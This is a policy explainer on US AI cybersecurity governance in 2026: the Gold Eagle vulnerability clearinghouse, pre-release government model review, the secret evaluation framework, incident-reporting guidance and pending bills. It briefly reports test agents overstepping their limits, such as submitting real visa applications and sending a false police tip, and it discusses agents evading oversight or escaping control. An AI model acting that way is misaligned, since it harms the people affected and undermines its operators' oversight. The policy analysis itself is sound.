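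### How the clearinghouse is meant to work

Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA. According to the White House text, the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws to avoid duplicated work, find and confirm flaws, and help get patches written and distributed in order of urgency. Companies take part voluntarily.

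The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, 12 days after the order's deadline. CISA described the clearinghouse's software a month later. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes the valid ones to VINCE, an existing platform for confidentially telling software makers about flaws. A coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE.

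Suppose Tarn, the imaginary company, discovers in testing that its model can exploit an unknown flaw in a common type of server software. A score of one success in five attempts is not enough to act on, so Tarn has to report the flaw itself:

1. Tarn sends a description of the flaw and evidence that it works.
2. Gold Eagle checks the report and whether anyone has already sent the same one.
3. The coordination centre contacts the software's maker through VINCE and keeps the flaw secret while the maker writes a patch.
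4. The maker publishes the patch, and CISA and the clearinghouse tell operators how urgent it is.
5. Millbrook, the invented water company, installs the patch or, if it can't, disconnects the affected machine.

Gold Eagle can speed up the middle of this process, but it can't make Tarn report the flaw, the maker fix it or Millbrook install the patch. Tarn's lawyers might also worry about sharing the information. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* points out that the main legal protections for companies that share such information come from a 2015 law and were authorised only until 30 September 2026.

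### What it has done so far

At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun to take in reports, set priorities and coordinate the checking of flaws, but it gave no figures. The latest public account comes from Jay Gazlay, a CISA official responsible for managing software flaws. He told a conference on 28 October that the platform was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI sorting the submissions, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has handled, how many patches resulted or how long they took.

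Staffing may become a bottleneck. If Gold Eagle received 200,000 reports a year and only 5% needed four hours of an analyst's time, those would take 40,000 hours, enough work for more than 20 full-time analysts. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the coordination centre can't afford enough analysts for a programme of this size.

Gazlay's approach would reduce the load. He said that most flaws can safely go unpatched and that he needs proof of a flaw's impact before he tells anyone to act. He argued that organisations should focus on systems connected to the internet and on flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. He also said that they need a list of their software to know whether a report affects them. A small water company may not have such a list.

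Experts disagree about whether the government should run a clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, the security chief at a firm that protects AI-written code, thinks private companies are already doing the job well and would rather see CISA restored to its former strength. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thinks the government has an important role in warning people about flaws and telling them what to do. Chainguard runs its own coordination project, which Lorenc hopes will work with the clearinghouse. Both he and Moussouris expect most researchers to keep reporting flaws directly to the software's maintainers, so Gold Eagle will receive only some of the reports.

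Moussouris also warned that a central collection of unpatched flaws would be an attractive target for hackers. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* makes this worry more concrete by describing a series of intrusions at federal agencies in November, including one at the Treasury's financial crimes unit. None of the reports mentions Gold Eagle or VINCE, and a university centre, not the Treasury, operates VINCE. The clearinghouse could limit the damage from a theft by deleting the technical details of a flaw once a patch is available, but it has to keep the details of unpatched flaws, which are the most dangerous.

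## Government review of models before release since June 2026

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, arranges for officials to examine the AI models that are best at finding software flaws before most people can use them. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified test of cyber ability and a voluntary procedure for early access. Critics doubt that the procedure is really voluntary because, before the 60 days were up, the administration had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back a new one.

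### What section 3 sets up

The White House text describes a procedure with five parts:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good a model is at hacking.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
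4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offers the government three days still complies with the order. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often say it ends at the public release. If Tarn, the imaginary company, gives officials its model on 1 September, partners can have it from 1 October, and Tarn can wait as long as it likes before releasing it to the public.

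The order doesn't specify what happens if an assessment finds a dangerous capability. If the NSA finds that Tarn's model can shut down a power station, officials can ask Tarn to delay the release, but section 3 gives them no power to require it. The section's last clause rules out using it to create compulsory licences, preclearance or permits for new models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so Tarn couldn't sue under it if it thought the NSA had misjudged its model.

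Because the threshold is secret, Tarn can't work out from its own tests whether its model qualifies. It has to ask the government, which reveals that it may have a dangerous model. Companies wanted clarity early in development for this reason, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but only "as appropriate".

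The Congressional Research Service says the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results. Companies that do not take part avoid those questions, so the most careful developers may get the closest scrutiny.

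### How it differs from the 2023 design

Biden's reporting system and Trump's review have almost nothing in common except their purpose.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations of training compute, or a very large cluster | Cyber ability above a classified threshold |
| How a company learns its status | Its own arithmetic, before training | By asking the government |
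| Duty | Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act | None |
| What officials receive | The company's account of its plans, security and red-team results | Access to the model |
| When | From the planning of the run | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Risks covered | CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, evasion of human control | Cyber attacks |
| Secrecy | Public threshold, confidential reports | Classified benchmark and threshold, unpublished framework |

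The 2026 order lets officials test a model themselves, but only if the company offers it. They can do so much later than they heard about models under the 2023 order, when they had to rely on what companies told them.

Suppose Tarn's model is average at hacking but outstanding at virology. Biden's order would have required Tarn to report the training run and any biological tests it had done. The model wouldn't qualify for Trump's review, so federal specialists would see it only if Tarn had a separate testing agreement with CAISI.

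Like any capability threshold, the new trigger can cover a strong hacker trained with little compute, but here only if its developer comes forward.

A government could use both designs. If companies had to notify it of large training runs, officials would know which ones to approach, and access to the finished model would let them check what those companies had reported. The Trump administration has access to finished models but no longer receives compulsory notice of large training runs.

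### The interventions of June and July

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad or share with foreign nationals, but these removed the public's access to both models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again.

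Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology firm, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the controls completely at the end of the month, ending the shutdown, but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

On 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and gave the government their names, saying it did this at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July. On 21 July, Google said it had also given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

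The pressure on these companies varied widely. Anthropic faced a legal order. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. Google's case looks most like the cooperation Trump described in his order, although the framework for it did not yet exist. It isn't publicly known whether officials found anything in GPT-5.6 during the 13 days, so outsiders can't judge whether the delay made anyone safer.

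### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the text with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

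Trump's order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework. A White House official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the problems could train its model to fail them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks the NSA fears most. This argument does not apply to most of the framework, which is supposed to cover matters such as how officials protect a company's secrets, who signs a nondisclosure agreement and how a company becomes a trusted partner. Publishing these rules would let start-ups see whether they could take part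 and would give attackers little help.

Trusted partners may also gain commercially. A security firm that gets a model a month before its competitors can find flaws in its customers' systems first and build products around the model. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. It was also unclear in August whether any foreign government could be a partner, though hospitals and banks in allied countries run much of the same software as American ones.

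The order may also explain why CAISI stopped publishing its research. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the order. CAISI still published detailed assessments of Chinese models that summer, so the pause seems to have applied mainly to reviews of American developers' models.

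One provision of the framework did become public. It says that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3, because it depends on cooperation before release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the hands-off approach could help Chinese open-source companies.

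Hoefer is right that a voluntary American review can't do much about a Chinese developer. An American company that plans to publish a model's weights is more worrying. It can't recall the weights, so a review before release matters more for that model than for one that stays on the company's own computers, where the company can add a safeguard later. The government would have to persuade the company to delay, and the framework gives officials no further role once the weights are published.

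### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner makes the most detailed case that the administration has created a licensing system. He wrote both the article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, and the longer one for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, so these are not independent assessments. He argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. In his account, the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and Congress has passed no law authorising this. He also treats the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

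Conner is also concerned that the administration could abuse a review process that has no published rules. He writes that it could give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other, or delay one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the President's family had invested. He does not claim that either has happened. He also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

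The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, also objects that the government won't disclose its evaluation criteria, the trusted partners or the reasoning behind its decisions. Critics with very different views of regulation therefore agree that companies should be able to read the rules.

The administration's defence begins with the order, which makes submission voluntary, limits access to 30 days and disclaims any power to license. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service also says the order stops short of formal licensing. Hoefer calls the framework "a pre-release cooperation mechanism". Supporters can also point out that GPT-5.6 reached the public in less than two weeks, which is less time than it takes to approve a drug or an aircraft.

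Read strictly, the no-licensing clause doesn't conflict with the June export controls, though Conner calls them a "stark contradiction" of it. The clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and the Commerce Department acted through its export controls, which section 3 doesn't mention. This helps the administration's legal case, but it also means that the clause protects companies much less than it seems to, because an agency that can't demand a licence under section 3 may be able to get the same result under another law.

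A licence requirement normally means that a company may not release a product without permission. Anthropic was in that position for most of June, and no other developer is known to have been. OpenAI's delay was closer to a voluntary concession, though refusing would have been unwise. "Licensing" therefore seems to describe fairly what the government showed it could do in June, but it exaggerates what the framework requires. The best test would be a company declining a review and releasing a strong model anyway, but participation is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether that has happened.

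The arrangement may be worse for a developer in some respects than an ordinary licence, because a licensing law would usually set out criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Conner wants Congress to give the President a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. This would give the government more formal power than section 3 does, but also give companies more protection against misuse of that power.

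### A proposal for independent assessors

The NSA director sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that this concentrates authority in one office and leaves nobody outside it with the expertise to catch its mistakes. A standard that is too easy to meet could send dozens of ordinary models to review, while one that is too hard to meet could miss a model comparable to Mythos. Because the whole process is classified, either error could last a long time.

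She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These nonprofits, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way, through FedRAMP.

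The centres would be independent of the companies but less so of the government. Several of them get much of their work from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and a centre might hesitate to criticise its main customer's benchmark. The proposal would still be an improvement, because a second group of experts could repeat the tests and record any disagreement. However, if an assessor needed ten of the 30 days, the NSA would have to finish its own work in the other 20 or do it in parallel.

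Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. These might include running a regional power grid or maintaining software that thousands of hospitals use. This seems the easier proposal to adopt, since publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark and would address the complaint about favouritism.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

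After the agent incidents of the summer, the administration began to look beyond cyber tests. In late September the heads of leading AI companies met Trump at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which suggests that they are not legally binding. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that focuses on internal controls and independent audits, and concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Microsoft took part in the August meeting on the framework but did not sign.

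On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to send Trump recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. If the 120 days run from the task force's creation, the recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that they will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

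At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked the President's council of science and technology advisers to study three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, describes the assignment. The risks in Biden's 2023 definition included two of these subjects, biosecurity and loss of control, but the June review covers neither. The study could lead to a wider review, but it doesn't itself give anyone access to a model.

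Democrats have questioned whether a task force can achieve much. Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts said the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, which supports Trahan's point. The next President could end the June review and the Force just as quickly.

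### Towards mandatory incident reports

The Force's most concrete work concerns how companies report incidents to the government. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website, the Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But its charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require companies to report breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards, which suggests that the Force doesn't think a general duty to report exists yet.

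NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on such incidents the day after the Force's first meeting. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance's central term, "control incident", means an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. If an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, the event belongs in a different category. Companies can also report near-misses, in which an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not happen.

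This definition covers far more than the state laws do. It includes control incidents that affect nobody outside the company, whereas most of the states' categories require death, injury or enormous damage. The visa applications would probably qualify, though nobody processed them. The guidance also asks companies to keep logs that are hard to alter, and to find the root cause of an incident and improve their controls before restarting the system. Officials who received many such reports could learn which safeguards fail repeatedly.

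A company has good reasons to be cautious about writing a candid report. Hoefer points out that the details that help prevent the next incident, such as when engineers knew about a problem, would also help anyone suing or prosecuting the company. In his June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. It is far from clear that this applies to a developer whose agent acted without instructions, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the possibility.

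The Force's choice of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to lead the design of the reporting process may add to this caution. His department has been fighting Anthropic in court for much of 2026, so Anthropic could end up describing its worst failures to its legal opponent. A civilian recipient such as CAISI or CISA would avoid this.

Michael was still working on the standards when the Force met on 12 November. Its members also discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December, CNA reported, so this protection may weaken just as the government asks for more reports. Michael had also promised on 4 November to publish all laws and regulations that apply to AI companies within "the next week or two", according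 to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. It is unclear whether the Force has done so.

### The bills in Congress

Several bills would replace parts of this voluntary system with legal duties. None has become law.

| Proposal | Trigger | Department or agency in charge | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | A dangerous incident involving a designated, highly capable model | Commerce | Introduced in the summer |
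| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for larger companies | Commerce | Introduced on 23 July, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident, or a model the government considers too dangerous | Homeland Security | Introduced in the summer |
| American AI Security Act | Planned release of a covered model | NSA, under Commerce rules | Introduced on 10 November |
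| Anthropic's draft bill | Very large models from companies with high AI revenue or research spending | Commerce | Private draft |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released in June. The draft targeted the largest frontier developers and gave them 15 days to report an incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the LessWrong forum, notes that the FRONTIER Act would shorten this deadline to 72 hours, create a public register of large developers, and require those developers to disclose who owns them.

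Its compute threshold is the usual 10^26 operations, including those used for later modifications. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on this scale, so it can't avoid the law by keeping the model unfinished or unreleased. Licensed private organisations would also continually assess the largest developers, and GAO would report each year on whether these assessors are still independent of the companies.

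The July version of the bill would also have overridden state laws on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan is changing this so that federal law would replace only weaker state rules, Lau and colleagues report. She also wants developers to disclose and audit their use of AI systems to build new ones. If the override stayed as broad as in the July version, federal duties that a future administration might enforce less strictly could replace some of the California and New York duties described earlier.

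The AI Incident Reporting Act is narrower and probably easier to pass. Sponsored by the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, it would require companies to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of learning about certain incidents, such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight. In the most serious cases, the department would have 48 hours to tell Congress, according to PYMNTS. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* puts the maximum penalty at $2 million per violation, with each further day counted as a separate offence. A company that reported 30 days late could owe up to about $60 million, twenty times the highest fine for a repeat violation in New York. The bill would also keep the reports from the public, which would address part of the problem Hoefer describes.

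All these deadlines begin when the company discovers the incident. One of Anthropic's test models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company noticed in late September. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened this delay of more than two months by at most a few days. A law that also required developers to monitor their agents during tests would address the time before discovery, which made up most of the delay.

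Moran also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act with the California Democrat Ted Lieu. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would let Homeland Security order leading companies to slow down or shut off a dangerous model, and would require them to build the technical means to do so. The department knows infrastructure well, but its usual AI work is advice and assessment. It would need far more technical staff to decide within hours whether a model should keep running.

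Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act comes closest to making the June review law, because it would require submission to the NSA.

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill's provisions, which draw on a framework the company published in June. The framework covers developers of very large models only if they have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Under the bill, these developers would report major incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1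 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

Anthropic has an interest in this provision because the government shut down its models in June without court approval. Requiring that approval would protect every developer from arbitrary decisions, and a judge can act within hours in an emergency. But the threshold for harm is very high. A model that was likely to disable a few hospitals for a week, at a cost of $200 million, could stay on the market unless the government also expected many casualties.

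### The votes needed in 2027

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will expire. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join all the Democrats. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers. If everyone voted, at least 11 Republican senators would have to support the override and, with 259 Democrats in the House, so would 31 Republican representatives. 80,000 Hours is a group that wants stronger AI laws. Its *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* describes 60 votes as achievable but a veto override as hard without weakening the rules. It also cites signs that mandatory incident reports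 and shutdown powers might attract enough support from both parties.

Trump's position could still change, because the Force is itself considering mandatory reports. Michael has warned that without a framework people trust, "535 legislators" could write rules that kill the industry. His remark suggests the administration would prefer to write the rules itself. Its recommendations will arrive within about a month of the new Congress taking office.
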